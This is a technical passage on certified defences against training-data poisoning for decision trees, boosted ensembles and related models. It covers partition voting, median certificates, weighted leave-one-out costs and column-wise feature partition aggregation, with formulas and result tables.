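Their results are for neural networks on images. On MNIST's 60,000 handwritten digits, with k = 100, they report a certified accuracy of 91.1% for 100 arbitrary changes. A vote gap of 31 percentage points is enough to certify a prediction against that many changes. On the 13,007 images of ones and sevens, with k = 50, certified accuracy was 96.95% for 50 changes. Antidote's figure on the same images is much lower, at 38% for 64 removals, but it is for a single tree rather than an ensemble of 1,000 models.

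Ones and sevens are easy to tell apart, so a model can do well with 50 examples. Models trained on tabular data may need more. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks*, trained ensembles of linear models and boosted trees on separate parts of six tabular datasets. Training on the smallest parts lowered the ensembles' highest certified accuracy by up to 28% compared with training on all the data. They note that image classifiers can make up for small samples with pretrained models or altered copies of the images, but that these methods are less available for tabular data.

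As of October 2026, certification still takes a lot of computation. In *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, Rose and Oprea (2026) train 10,000 models on MNIST and 1,000 on the CIFAR10 image collection. Their method is more general than bagging and reproduces the bagging certificate as a special case. It adds random noise to the features as well as sampling the records, so it can certify more than plain bagging if the attacker can change each record only slightly. On MNIST, the advantage is substantial when each image can change by a distance of 1, but almost disappears at a distance of 2. Plain bagging does as well against attackers who can rewrite a record completely.

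### An ensemble of random forests

A forest can also be a single voter in a larger ensemble. In *On the Robustness of Random Forest Against Untargeted Data Poisoning*, Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues (2022) divided the training data among 3 to 21 forests and took a majority vote. They poisoned the data at random and measured how much accuracy fell, but did not try to prove anything about the result.

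To assign a record, their program joins the record's feature values into a string, hashes the string and divides the hash by the number of forests, N. The remainder determines which of N buckets the record goes in. The program then assigns the records in each bucket to the N forests in turn, so every forest gets about the same number from each bucket and no two forests share a record.

The four datasets concern musk molecules, Android malware, spam emails and signs of diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease. Anisetti and colleagues tried four kinds of poisoning, each on 10% to 35% of the training records. One flips labels. The other three set some of the features to zero, replace them with values typical of the opposite class, or move them outside their valid range. Each result is an average over five runs.

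The table shows accuracy with label flipping, for a single forest and for 21 forests.

| Dataset | Training records | One forest: clean | 10% flipped | 35% flipped | 21 forests: clean | 10% flipped | 35% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | 1,628 | 91.9% | 88.4% | 69.5% | 88.2% | 89.0% | 81.4% |
| Android malware | 11,607 | 98.8% | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.1% | 97.2% | 96.2% |
| Spambase | 2,901 | 94.9% | 91.7% | 77.5% | 90.1% | 90.5% | 90.2% |
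| Diabetic retinopathy | 864 | 69.9% | 68.1% | 52.3% | 67.6% | 66.2% | 58.3% |

With 35% of the labels flipped, a single forest loses 17 to 23 percentage points. The 21 forests lose about one point on the malware data and none on Spambase, but about seven on Musk and nine on diabetic retinopathy, the two smallest datasets.

The protection lowers accuracy on clean data by 1.7 to 4.8 points. At a poisoning rate of 10%, the single forest is still more accurate than the 21 forests on Spambase and diabetic retinopathy. Three forests are a better choice at that rate, because they are more accurate than the single forest on all four datasets and lose at most 1.5 points on clean data.

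Changing the features lowers a single forest's accuracy by only 0.4 points on average. Dividing the data among several forests then makes accuracy worse, because the ensemble starts from a lower accuracy and loses about as much to the poisoning. With these three kinds of poisoning, going from 3 to 21 forests lowers accuracy by a further 2.8 points on average.

The ensemble's improvement probably comes from averaging, because forests that share no training records learn different mistakes. A bagging certificate relies on keeping bad records away from most of the voters. That does not happen here, because when 35% of labels are flipped at random, about 35% of each forest's labels are wrong. An attacker who chose which labels to flip could make the forests' mistakes coincide, and the experiments do not test this.

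Robustness to label flips can be proved, but only for far fewer flips than the experiments used. The hash assigns records to forests using only their features, so a record with a flipped label stays in the same forest and can affect only that forest's vote. If all 21 forests agree and their training is reproducible, ten flips cannot change the outcome, because at least 11 forests keep their votes. Ten labels are less than 0.1% of the malware data, and the experiments on that data flipped at least 1,160.

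Even this simple argument fails when an attacker adds or removes a record, because the assignment rule then moves every later record in the same bucket to a different forest. One change can therefore alter every forest's training data. Assigning each record to a forest by its hash alone avoids the problem, although the forests may then differ slightly in size.

### Splits chosen without the data

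The certificates so far assume that one bad record can corrupt a model completely. For a decision tree, much of that danger comes from the choice of splits. If the learner chooses the splits without using the training data, the attacker can only change which records are in each leaf, and a proof requires only counting.

*SoK* (2021), a survey of privacy-preserving methods for training trees, describes "completely random trees", whose structure is random and fixed in advance. The learner uses the training data only to prune the tree and label its leaves. A certificate based on counting works only if the tree is not pruned, because pruning changes the leaves in response to the data.

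Some learners that choose splits at random still depend on the training data in ways an attacker can exploit. Totally randomised trees, as *Understanding Random Forests* (2014) describes them, ignore the labels but draw each threshold between a feature's smallest and largest values in the training data. An attacker can therefore move the thresholds by adding one extreme value. Using a range known in advance, such as 0 to 255 for pixel brightness, prevents this. Extremely randomised trees usually try several random splits and keep the best, so their structure depends on the labels as well as the feature values.

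Hammoudeh and Lowd give a formula for any model that divides the possible inputs into fixed regions, and they name fully random trees as an example. Their main subject is regression, where the model predicts a number. Suppose that a leaf holds T training records and predicts their median, and that the user wants a guarantee that the prediction will not rise above some limit. If V is the set of records in the leaf whose values are at or below the limit, the guarantee holds for up to

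R = 2|V| − T − 1

insertions and deletions. There are |V| records on the predicted side of the limit and T − |V| on the other, so the predicted side leads by 2|V| − T. Each insertion or deletion reduces the lead by at most one, and the median stays on the predicted side as long as the lead is at least one.

In their example, a leaf holds the values 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, and the limit is 5.4. Four of the five values are below the limit, so R = 2 × 4 − 5 − 1 = 2. Adding two very large values moves the median from 4 to 5, which is still below the limit. Adding a third moves it to 5.5, which is above the limit.

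For classification with two labels, V is the set of records with the majority label. A leaf with 80 white records and 20 black ones has R = 160 − 100 − 1 = 59. An altered record counts as two changes, so the leaf tolerates 29 altered records. After 29 flipped labels, white still leads 51 to 49. Changes to records in other leaves don't affect this leaf unless they move a record into it.

In the 13-point example, if someone fixes the split x ≤ 10 before seeing the data, an input of 5 falls in a leaf with seven white records and two black ones, so R = 14 − 9 − 1 = 4. The prediction is robust to any four insertions or deletions, whereas Antidote could not prove robustness to even one removal when the learner chose the split from the data. But someone who hasn't seen the data has no reason to pick x ≤ 10. It is the only one of the 14 whole-number thresholds from 0 to 13 that gives an R of 4 for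 this input, and the thresholds 2, 3 and 4 lead to a tie or a black majority.

A forest can make up for some of the bad splits. Suppose every tree has fixed random splits and uses all the training records. If more than half the trees predict the same label, each with an R of at least r, no combination of r insertions and deletions can change the majority vote. Giving each tree its own part of the data would weaken the guarantee. Hammoudeh and Lowd show that for nearest-neighbour models, dividing the data this way roughly halves the certified budget, because the attacker only has to corrupt about half the models.

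Deeper random trees can separate the classes better, but their leaves hold fewer records. If a split divides the leaf of 80 white and 20 black records evenly without making it purer, R falls from 59 to 29 in each half.

Hammoudeh and Lowd did not test random trees, so the loss of accuracy in practice is unknown. Their closest evidence comes from nearest-neighbour regression, which they also certify by counting. Its highest certified accuracy was below that of the ensembles on all six datasets, in one case by a factor of 3.5, but it withstood more poisoning on the predictions it could certify. For house prices in Ames, Iowa, with up to 4% of the training set changed, it guaranteed that 30% of predictions would stay within 15% of the true price. The best ensemble guaranteed this for 50% of predictions, but only with up to 1% of the training set changed.

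## Boosted trees trained on separate parts of the data

When submodels train on random samples, some records end up in many more samples than others, and an attacker does the most damage by changing those records. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) avoids this by dividing the training data into parts that share no records, training one submodel on each part, and having the submodels vote. Changing one record can then change at most one vote.

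In boosted trees, one bad record can affect every later tree. Partition voting suits them because it treats a whole boosted ensemble as a single submodel. A bad record may ruin every tree in that submodel, but it is not in the other submodels' training data.

### One change, one vote

Levine and Feizi choose a number of parts, k, and a rule that turns any record into a whole number. They divide that number by k, and the remainder determines which part the record goes in. The ensemble predicts the label with the most votes and breaks ties using a fixed order of the labels.

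Count each insertion or deletion of a record as one change. Suppose the winning label has a votes and the runner-up has b. One change alters one part, so at most one submodel votes differently afterwards. The worst it can do is switch from the winner to the runner-up, which reduces the winner's lead by two. After r changes, the lead is still at least a − b − 2r. The prediction therefore stays the same as long as

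r ≤ ⌊(a − b − τ) / 2⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down, and τ is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 if it would lose. With more than two labels, the same calculation applies to each rival of the winner, and the smallest result is the certified budget.

For example, if 101 submodels vote 70 to 31, the lead is 39 and the prediction tolerates 19 changes. In the worst case, 19 changes leave the vote at 51 to 50, and a twentieth reverses it. Even a unanimous vote tolerates only 50 changes, because 51 could flip a majority of the submodels.

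The guarantee works in both directions. It covers every training set that differs from the one in hand by at most n insertions and deletions in total:

Δ(T) = {T′ : |T ∖ T′| + |T′ ∖ T| ≤ n}.

So the same certificate covers fake records already added, genuine records that are missing, and records that may arrive later, while Antidote's proofs cover only the fake ones.

Altering a record counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion, because the altered version may be assigned to a different part. The 70–31 vote therefore tolerates nine altered records. A label flip counts as one change if the assignment rule ignores labels, so the same ensemble tolerates 19 flips.

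This certificate has no probability of error because, unlike a bagging certificate, it does not depend on estimated vote shares. It also tends to be stronger. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) compares published results for the CIFAR-10 image collection with ten poisoned records. Partition voting reached a certified accuracy of more than 46%, while methods based on random sampling stayed below 40%, although the two kinds of method assume slightly different threats.

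### Assigning records and fixing the training

The guarantee holds only if each record's assignment to a part depends only on the record itself. If a file of 1,010 records were instead divided in order, with ten going to each of 101 submodels, inserting one record at the top would move every later record down by one place and could change every vote.

A rule that uses only the record's own values prevents this. For images, Levine and Feizi use the total brightness of all the pixels. For a table, a program could hash the row's feature values. An attacker who knows the rule can choose which part a fake record goes in, but this does not weaken the guarantee, because the proof already assumes that every change reaches a different submodel that votes for the winner.

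The requirement is looser if the attacker can only flip labels. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (Gosch, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version in which the rule may also use any data that the attacker cannot change. Under label flipping, that includes the features of all the records. A program can therefore sort the records by their features and assign them in turn to parts of equal size.

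Preparing the data can also make the parts depend on each other. Rescaling each feature using its average and spread in the training set is common, but doing so before dividing the data would let one extreme record change the values in every part. For that reason, Hammoudeh and Lowd did not rescale features this way in their experiments with voting ensembles. They did add features that can be calculated from a single record, such as a home's total floor area.

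Training must be deterministic because the proof assumes that a submodel's vote stays fixed if its training data is unchanged. In the 70–31 example, 19 changes leave at least 82 submodels with exactly the same training data. If retraining on the same data could produce a different submodel, some of those 82 votes might change, and the count would be wrong. Levine and Feizi fix the random seed and sort the records within each part before training, so that their order in the file has no effect. They use a different seed for each part, which makes the submodels less likely to make the same mistakes.

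Like Antidote's proofs, this one takes the training settings as given. Hammoudeh and Lowd tuned the number of trees, their depth and other settings on held-out data and used the same settings for every submodel, so a few poisoned held-out records could affect all the submodels.

### From votes to numbers

Boosted trees are often used to predict a number, such as a price, instead of a label. For these tasks, Hammoudeh and Lowd take the median of the submodels' predictions. Averaging them would give no guarantee, because an attacker who corrupted one submodel could shift the average by any amount. With an odd number of submodels, the median passes a limit only if more than half of the predictions do, however extreme some of them are.

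This turns regression back into a vote. For an upper limit, each submodel that predicts a value at or below the limit counts as a vote for staying below it, and each of the others counts as a vote against. If k is odd and A of the k submodels are at or below the limit, the median stays there for up to

R = A − (k + 1)/2

changes. With 101 submodels and 70 of them at or below the limit, R is 70 − 51 = 19, the same as for labels. (The formula for the median of a single leaf is about twice as generous, because a change there adds or removes one value, whereas a ruined submodel replaces a low value with a high one.)

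A user will usually want a lower limit as well. Its budget is calculated the same way, but from the number of predictions at or above the limit, and the smaller of the two budgets applies. Suppose 101 submodels estimate the price of a house, and the acceptable range is $170,000 to $230,000. Twenty predictions are too low, 60 are in the range and 21 are too high. For the upper limit, 80 predictions are at or below $230,000, so R is 29. For the lower limit, 81 are at or above $170,000, so R is 30. The median therefore stays in the range for any 29 changes.

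A 60-to-41 vote between two labels would withstand only nine changed votes. Regression does better here because the wrong predictions partly cancel out. An estimate that is too low still helps keep the median below the upper limit, and the attacker has to push the median past one limit or the other.

Using the median instead of the mean does not seem to make predictions less accurate. Hammoudeh and Lowd compared the two in 15 ensembles, without poisoning. The median was more accurate in 11, the mean was more accurate in three, and they tied in one.

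### When one change is not enough

Partition voting assumes that a single change to a submodel's training data lets the attacker choose its prediction. Hammoudeh and Lowd call this the unit-cost assumption. It makes certification easy because the submodels don't have to be examined, but it is often too pessimistic. For example, a boosted ensemble trained on 200 houses may give nearly the same estimate when one house is missing.

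Their weighted version drops the assumption. For each submodel on the right side of the limit, let its cost be the smallest number of changes to its part that would move its prediction to the wrong side. The attacker has to move

m = A − (k + 1)/2 + 1

submodels, and will pick the cheapest ones. The certified budget is the total cost of the m cheapest submodels, minus one.

In the 70–31 example, m is 20. If each of the 70 agreeing submodels fails after one deletion, the budget is 20 − 1 = 19, as before. If each needs two deletions, the budget is 40 − 1 = 39. When the submodels differ, the budget depends on the 20 that need the fewest deletions. If ten of the 70 fail after one deletion and the other 60 need two, the attacker targets those ten first and then ten of the others, so the budget is 10 + 20 − 1 = 29. If 20 fail after one deletion, the budget is 19, no matter how many deletions the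 other 50 need.

Hammoudeh and Lowd test whether one deletion can move a submodel's prediction to the wrong side of the limit by retraining the submodel repeatedly, leaving out a different record each time. This takes s extra training runs for a part with s records. If the original and all s retrained versions predict a value on the right side, moving the prediction to the wrong side takes at least two deletions. Because the method tries every possible single deletion, it only has to assume that the learner is deterministic.

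Across the whole ensemble, this requires one training run per record plus one per submodel. One experiment divides 12,000 house sales in Austin, Texas, into 51 parts of about 235 records each. Training the 51 submodels took 111 seconds on one processor core, and the leave-one-out proofs raised the total to about seven hours. The training runs are independent, so a user can spread them over many cores. The models can be reused for every later input, but each input also has to go through all the retrained ones.

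Proving that a submodel needs three deletions requires leaving out each pair of records in turn, as well as each single record. The 51 Austin parts contain about 1.4 million pairs, and testing them all would take over a month on the same core, so the experiments stop at two deletions.

Leave-one-out retraining works only for deletions. A part with 235 records has 235 possible deletions, but an inserted record could have any features and any target value, so trying every insertion is impossible. A submodel that withstands every single deletion may still fail when an attacker adds one extreme record. The 70–31 ensemble, in which each of the 70 majority submodels withstands any one deletion, is therefore guaranteed to tolerate 39 deletions, but only 19 changes if insertions are also possible.

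The deletion guarantee is enough if the only concern is that the training data already contains fake records. It does not cover missing records, altered ones or later additions.

For submodels that are single classification trees, Antidote could in principle give a lower bound on how many removals it takes to change each tree's prediction. If it proves that n removals can't change the prediction, then changing it takes at least n + 1. But Antidote's bounds are loosest on small training sets, where leave-one-out retraining is exact and quick.

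Hammoudeh and Lowd suggest machine unlearning as a possible shortcut but did not test it. Machine unlearning updates a trained model so that it no longer reflects a given record, and researchers have built random forests that support it. Deleting one record often leaves most of a tree's splits unchanged, so a forest that stores the counts behind each split could update those counts and rebuild only the branches whose best split has changed. A user would train one forest per part and then remove each record in turn, starting from the original forest each time. The removal has to be exact, meaning that it produces the same forest as training without the record. After an approximate update, the forest might keep a prediction that retraining would change, and the proof would fail.

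### Parts that overlap

Another pessimistic assumption in partition voting is that the attacker can always pick submodels that vote for the winner. Wang and colleagues make this harder by using each record to train several submodels.

The method first divides the data into kd small blocks, where d is a whole number. A fixed rule then sends each block to d of the kd submodels, so that each submodel receives d blocks. A submodel still trains on 1/k of the data, as in partition voting, but there are d times as many submodels. With d = 1, the method is ordinary partition voting.

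Spreading a bad record across more submodels makes the ensemble more robust because the attacker can no longer target a single submodel. Some of the d submodels that a changed record reaches already vote for the runner-up, so the attacker gains nothing by corrupting them.

Suppose k is 101 and d is 10, and the 1,010 submodels vote 700 to 310. If no block reaches more than seven submodels that vote for the winner, 27 changes can move at most 189 votes, which still leaves the winner ahead 511 to 499. Partition voting with the same vote shares tolerates 19 changes. But if some blocks reach ten submodels that all vote for the winner, an attacker will choose those blocks, and most of the advantage over partition voting can disappear.

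In experiments with neural networks on three image datasets, Wang and colleagues raised certified accuracy by up to 3.1, 3.9 and 4.8 percentage points. Accuracy on clean data stayed about the same, and the main drawback was having to train up to 32 times as many networks.

Their bound adds up the damage from each changed block as if no two blocks reached the same submodel. The exact budget can be higher, because ruining a submodel twice doesn't help the attacker. Computing it requires finding the fewest blocks that together reach m submodels on the right side of the limit. Hammoudeh and Lowd prove that this problem, a version of set cover, is NP-hard. Fast approximate methods exist, but their margin of error is usually larger than the gain from overlapping parts.

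Hammoudeh and Lowd therefore use an integer program, which is an optimisation problem whose variables are whole numbers. Let wⱼ be the number of changes to block j. For each submodel t on the right side of the limit, let cₜ be its cost, and let zₜ be 1 if the attacker ruins it and 0 otherwise. The solver minimises the total number of changes,

Σⱼ wⱼ,

subject to two conditions. The attacker must ruin at least m submodels, so Σₜ zₜ ≥ m. And each ruined submodel must receive enough changes, so for every t, the sum of wⱼ over the blocks that t trains on must be at least cₜzₜ. The certified budget is the minimum minus one.

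The published program does this when some costs are above one. When all costs are one, it requires only m − 1 ruined submodels and does not subtract one at the end. The two versions agree if the parts are separate, but if they overlap, the unit-cost version can give a budget that is one too high. For example, if four of five submodels are below the limit and one block feeds two of those four, one change to that block can push both submodels, and therefore the median, above the limit. The correct budget is then 0, but the unit-cost version gives 1.

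Hammoudeh and Lowd noticed that their weighted program sometimes gives a budget one lower than the unit-cost program does, and attributed the difference to slack in the weighted bound. The example shows that the lower budget can be correct, so the results below for overlapping parts come from the weighted program.

The solver had 20 minutes for each problem. In most cases it either finished almost at once or ran out of time. When it runs out of time, it can still report a proven lower limit on the number of changes, which gives a valid but possibly smaller budget.

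### Results for XGBoost submodels

Hammoudeh and Lowd tested two kinds of submodel: ridge regression, which is a linear method, and XGBoost, a widely used program for training boosted trees. For each of six datasets, they reported results for whichever did better on held-out data. XGBoost did better on three datasets, called Ames, Austin and Life. Ames and Austin contain house prices in two American cities, and a prediction counts as accurate if it is within 15% of the true price. Life contains national statistics for predicting life expectancy, and a prediction counts as accurate if it is within three years.

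Here, certified accuracy is the share of test inputs whose prediction is within the tolerance and provably stays there under any poisoning up to the given budget. Each figure is an average over at least ten trials, each with at least 100 test inputs.

Dividing the data lowers accuracy considerably. The next table compares one XGBoost model trained on all the data with an ensemble that has overlapping parts, weighted costs and the largest number of parts tested. The ensemble's figure is for a budget of one deletion.

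| Dataset | Training records | Features | Accuracy of one model | Parts | Records per submodel | Certified accuracy, one deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ames | 2,600 | 253 | 90.4% | 251 | about 10 | 66.0% |
| Austin | 12,000 | 315 | 71.3% | 701 | about 17 | 43.6% |
| Life | 2,600 | 204 | 92.7% | 201 | about 13 | 65.7% |

The loss is between 24 and 28 percentage points, and it comes almost entirely from the small training sets rather than the deletion. Each submodel learns to predict house prices from only ten to 17 sales, with far more features than records. Mixup, which adds blends of existing training records, improved the XGBoost ensembles by several points.

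Splitting the data did not reduce ridge regression's accuracy on two larger datasets. On 308,000 weather records, a single ridge model was accurate on 85.9% of test inputs, while 3,001 submodels, each trained on about 100 records with 140 features, had a certified accuracy of 86.7% for one change. The XGBoost datasets are smaller and have more features, so the comparison does not show that boosted trees themselves perform worse than ridge regression on small parts.

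The following table shows what the ensembles can certify at larger budgets. The figures for separate parts with unit costs cover both insertions and deletions, and the weighted figures cover only deletions.

| Dataset | Parts | Budget | Share of training set | Separate parts, unit costs | Separate parts, weighted | Overlapping parts, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ames | 25 | 12 | 0.5% | 11.0% | 23.7% | 48.8% |
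| Ames | 251 | 20 | 0.8% | 51.8% | 51.8% | 57.9% |
| Ames | 251 | 40 | 1.5% | 37.1% | 37.1% | 45.3% |
| Ames | 251 | 60 | 2.3% | 15.3% | 15.3% | 32.8% |
| Austin | 701 | 40 | 0.3% | 34.5% | 34.5% | 36.9% |
| Austin | 701 | 120 | 1.0% | 13.1% | 13.1% | 18.9% |
| Life | 201 | 30 | 1.2% | 46.6% | 46.6% | 52.9% |
| Life | 201 | 60 | 2.3% | 23.3% | 24.4% | 34.4% |
| Life | 201 | 90 | 3.5% | 0.1% | 12.8% | 18.0% |

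In the main result, an ensemble with overlapping parts and weighted costs certifies about 50% of predictions on Ames and Life when 1% of the training set, or 26 records, is corrupted. Because of this design, the guarantee applies to deletions. Ordinary partition voting also covers insertions and comes close to the same figure. On Life it certifies 46.6% of predictions for 30 changes, and on Ames the figure for 26 changes must lie between 37.1% and 51.8%. On Austin, even the weighted ensemble certifies only 18.9% of predictions at 1% corruption.

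For XGBoost, weighted costs alone helped only in some cases. On Ames with 251 parts and on all the Austin ensembles, weighted and unit costs gave identical results for separate parts at every budget reported. A submodel trained on ten houses probably depends on each of them, so enough submodels fail after one deletion to cancel the benefit of weighting. The weights helped on Ames with 25 parts of about 100 houses each, where certified accuracy for 12 deletions rose from 11.0% to 23.7%. They also helped on Life with 201 parts, mainly at budgets close to 100, the most that unit costs can certify with that many parts. For 90 deletions, certified accuracy there rose from 0.1% to 12.8%.

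Ridge regression benefited far more from the weights. If one change is assumed to be enough to alter a submodel's prediction, splitting the weather data into 51 parts allows at most 25 changes to be certified, even when all the submodels agree. With weights, 81.8% of predictions were certified for 35 deletions, because removing one of about 6,000 records hardly affects a linear model.

Combining weights with overlapping parts gave the XGBoost ensembles their best results at most larger budgets, but it takes a lot of computation. On Ames, each block goes to 17 submodels, so 251 parts become 4,267 boosted ensembles, and each ensemble has to be retrained once for every record in its training data, with that record left out. Based on the times Hammoudeh and Lowd give for separate parts, this would take about five hours on one core for Ames and 62 hours for Life.

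The best number of parts depends on the poisoning budget. On Ames with overlapping parts and weighted costs, 25 parts certify 70.1% of predictions against eight deletions. Against 20 deletions, 251 parts certify 57.9% and 125 parts certify 52.2%. Hammoudeh and Lowd advise using as few parts as the expected amount of poisoning allows.

### Later work on the vote and the submodels

*Run-Off Election* (2023) changes how the votes are counted. The submodels vote once to select the two most popular labels, and then vote again between those two. An attacker can change the prediction by changing the result of the second round or by getting the original winner eliminated in the first, so the certificate has to cover both. With only two labels, the second round repeats the first, so the method doesn't improve on a single vote for yes-or-no decisions such as loan approvals.

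The most relevant advance of 2026 is for label flips. EnsembleCert, by Mohgaonkar and colleagues, drops the assumption that a single flip can change a submodel's vote. It uses a separate certificate for each submodel instead, as Hammoudeh and Lowd had done for deletions. It also handles more than two labels, which makes the calculation harder because the number of flips needed to change a submodel's vote depends on the new label. For example, changing a vote from "cat" to "dog" might take far fewer flips than changing it to "truck".

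For each rival label, EnsembleCert computes the fewest flips that would put it ahead of the original winner, ignoring all other labels. Mohgaonkar and colleagues prove that the smallest of these numbers is also the fewest flips that change the ensemble's prediction. This holds because, if a third label overtakes both, making that label win would have taken no more flips. The problem then reduces to a form of the knapsack problem solvable in polynomial time, so overlapping parts are the only case here that needs a general integer program.

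The EnsembleCert experiments used neural networks and linear models. In one experiment on CIFAR-10, the median correctly classified image was certified against 219 flips with ten parts and 173 with 1,000 parts. The advantage over unit costs shrank as the number of parts grew and eventually disappeared, because a single flip could change a submodel trained on very few records. The XGBoost results for deletions on Ames follow the same pattern.

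EnsembleCert could also work with boosted trees. With two labels, a part with s records has only s possible single flips, so retraining the submodel once for each would show whether changing its prediction takes at least two flips. Unlike leave-one-out retraining, this would cover the whole threat, because a flipped label can take only one value.

Gosch and colleagues address the shortage of data in each part for graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a network, such as papers linked by citations. On one citation dataset with seven classes, 281 parts would leave each submodel with about four labelled papers. For attacks that flip labels, they let each submodel use the features and links of every paper and add its own confident predictions to its training labels. This doesn't weaken the guarantee, because the added labels depend only on the submodel's own part and on data that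 the attacker cannot change. By the same reasoning, boosted trees could use the features of every record in a table when only the labels may be poisoned.

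## Boosted trees trained on separate features

The budgets so far are counted in training records, so they don't help when an attacker controls a whole column. Suppose a weather service trains a model on a table with one column per sensor, and someone takes over the humidity sensor. Every training record and every later input then has a false humidity value. The attacker has altered 100% of the records, but the record-based certificates for boosted trees cover changes to only a few per cent. A lender that buys credit scores from one company and employment data from another faces the same problem if one supplier is dishonest.

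*Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2023) certifies predictions against this threat with feature partition aggregation. The method works like partition voting, but splits the data by column instead of by record, so each submodel trains on every record with only some of the columns.

### Counting columns

Let J be the set of columns that the attacker has altered in the training data, in the input, or in both. The budget r is the largest allowed size of J. Within those columns the attacker may write any values in any number of records. The labels stay correct, and nobody adds or removes records. A prediction is robust if

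L(T′)(x′) = L(T)(x)

for every training set T′ and input x′ that differ from T and x in at most r columns altogether. A column that is false in both the training data and the input counts only once. Unlike the earlier certificates, this one doesn't assume that the input is genuine. It therefore also covers evasion attacks and backdoor attacks, in which the attacker plants a pattern in the training data and later uses the same pattern in an input to trigger a chosen prediction.

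The method divides the columns into k groups and trains one submodel on each group, with all the labels. If J contains none of a submodel's columns, its training data and its part of the input are unchanged, so deterministic training gives the same vote. The groups share no columns, so r altered columns can change at most r votes. The certified budget is therefore the winner's lead, minus one if the runner-up would win a tie, halved and rounded down. This is the same formula as in partition voting, but it counts columns instead of records.

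For example, if six of seven submodels predict rain and one predicts dry weather, the lead is five, so r is 2. An attacker who changes humidity in every training record, and both humidity and wind speed in the input, has altered only two columns. In the worst case, rain still wins by four votes to three. Altering a third column, in another group, could reverse the result.

For numerical predictions, the ensemble takes the median, which Hammoudeh and Lowd certify in the same way as when the submodels are trained on separate records. No prediction from 21 submodels can tolerate more than ten altered columns.

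This certificate does not replace the record-based ones. A single added record reaches every submodel, so it could change every vote.

The rules for preparing the data also differ. Rescaling a column by its own average and spread would break the guarantee of partition voting, but it is safe here because the result depends only on that column. Filling gaps in one column with values predicted from other columns does break the guarantee here. So does deleting every record with an implausible value in some column, because all the submodels lose those records. Calculated columns use up the budget faster. If a table lists basement area, first-floor area and their total, altering the basement area also alters the total, so it counts as two altered columns.

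### Choosing the groups

The proof works for any fixed grouping, but a poor grouping makes the submodels' votes less accurate. Hammoudeh and Lowd say that every group should contain enough information for a good prediction, since each wrong vote cancels a correct one. The division should also lose as little as possible of the information that columns carry in combination. For example, if latitude and date are in different groups, no submodel can learn that July is warm in one hemisphere and cold in the other.

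They recommend assigning columns at random to groups of nearly equal size when there is no knowledge of the subject to guide the choice. For images, spreading each group's pixels evenly across the picture works better, and on CIFAR-10 it raised certified accuracy by up to 15.6 percentage points over random groups. Giving each submodel a solid patch of the image did much worse than random assignment, because neighbouring pixels hold nearly the same information. Table columns have no such layout, and on weather data regular spacing was better than random assignment with 11 groups, worse with 21 and about equal with 31.

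Certified accuracy varies with how the columns are randomly assigned to groups. With 11 groups on the weather data and a budget of four altered columns, it had a standard deviation of 4.4 points across ten trials. Letting the groups overlap, so that each column went to 11 of 121 submodels, reduced the standard deviation to 1.9 points. It also raised certified accuracy for one altered column from 78.9% to 80.7%. For five altered columns, certified accuracy fell from 19.4% to 17.5%, probably because the bound for overlapping groups is loose.

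Hammoudeh and Lowd suggest tuning the grouping on validation data and say this data need not be clean. This is reasonable for accuracy, but the proof assumes the groups are already fixed. If false values in one column lead the user to choose a different grouping, every submodel may change. A user who wants the full guarantee should fix the groups in advance or tune them on data the attacker could not alter.

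### A second round of voting

With three or more labels, the ensemble can certify more by holding the run-off described for partition voting. In the second round, each submodel votes for whichever of the two leading labels it scores higher.

Suppose 21 submodels vote 9 for dry, 7 for rain and 5 for snow, and ties go to the label listed first. Under a single vote, dry leads by two, so the prediction tolerates one altered column. If four of the five snow voters prefer dry to rain, dry wins a run-off against rain by 13 to 8, and the prediction tolerates two altered columns.

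The attacker has two other options. One is to get snow into the second round in place of rain and have it win there, which requires enough changes for both steps. The other is to push dry out of the top two. Let g and g′ be dry's leads over the two rivals, each reduced by one if the rival would win a tie. Moving a vote from dry to one rival cuts that lead by two and the other by one, and the attacker needs both leads to be negative. The number of changes that dry can withstand is

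D(g, g′) = 1 + min{D(g − 2, g′ − 1), D(g − 1, g′ − 2)},

with D = 0 once the larger lead is at most 1, unless both equal 1. (The paper's appendix prints "smaller" for "larger" in this stopping rule, which gives needlessly low budgets.) Here D(2, 4) = 2. If snow would lose to dry by 14 to 7, the first option takes at least four changes, so the run-off certifies two columns where the single vote certifies one.

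The run-off raised certified accuracy by up to 12.3 points on MNIST and 3.8 on CIFAR-10, where the submodels were neural networks. It does not change the results for boosted trees, because certifying a median is equivalent to certifying a vote between two labels.

### Results with LightGBM

Hammoudeh and Lowd trained boosted trees on two tabular datasets with LightGBM, a program similar to XGBoost. Weather has about 3 million training records and 128 columns, and a prediction counts as accurate if it is within 3°C of the true temperature. Ames has 2,637 house sales and 352 columns, and the tolerance is 15%, as before. In both experiments, they assigned columns to groups at random.

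The main comparison is with randomised ablation, a method by Levine and Feizi that Jia and others later improved. It trains one model to work with most of the columns hidden, then hides a different random selection up to 100,000 times for each input and takes a vote. Its guarantee covers only changes to the input and has a small probability of being wrong. The next table shows certified accuracy for different budgets of altered columns. The ablation rows use the best setting for each budget, and the constant baseline always predicts the median of the training data.

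| Dataset | Method | Columns per group | Accuracy | 1 altered | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | One LightGBM model | 128 | 92.7% | – | – | – | – | – |
| Weather | 5 groups | about 26 | 85.3% | 77.4% | 62.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Weather | 11 groups | about 12 | 82.5% | 76.3% | 67.6% | 55.5% | 39.0% | 0% |
| Weather | 21 groups | about 6 | 76.1% | 70.8% | 64.7% | 57.7% | 50.0% | 33.0% |
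| Weather | 31 groups | about 4 | 67.1% | 62.8% | 58.2% | 53.4% | 48.8% | 38.5% |
| Weather | Randomised ablation | – | – | 56.7% | 46.2% | 41.2% | 36.2% | 29.5% |
| Weather | Constant | – | 21.9% | 21.9% | 21.9% | 21.9% | 21.9% | 21.9% |
| Ames | One LightGBM model | 352 | 88.1% | – | – | – | – | – |
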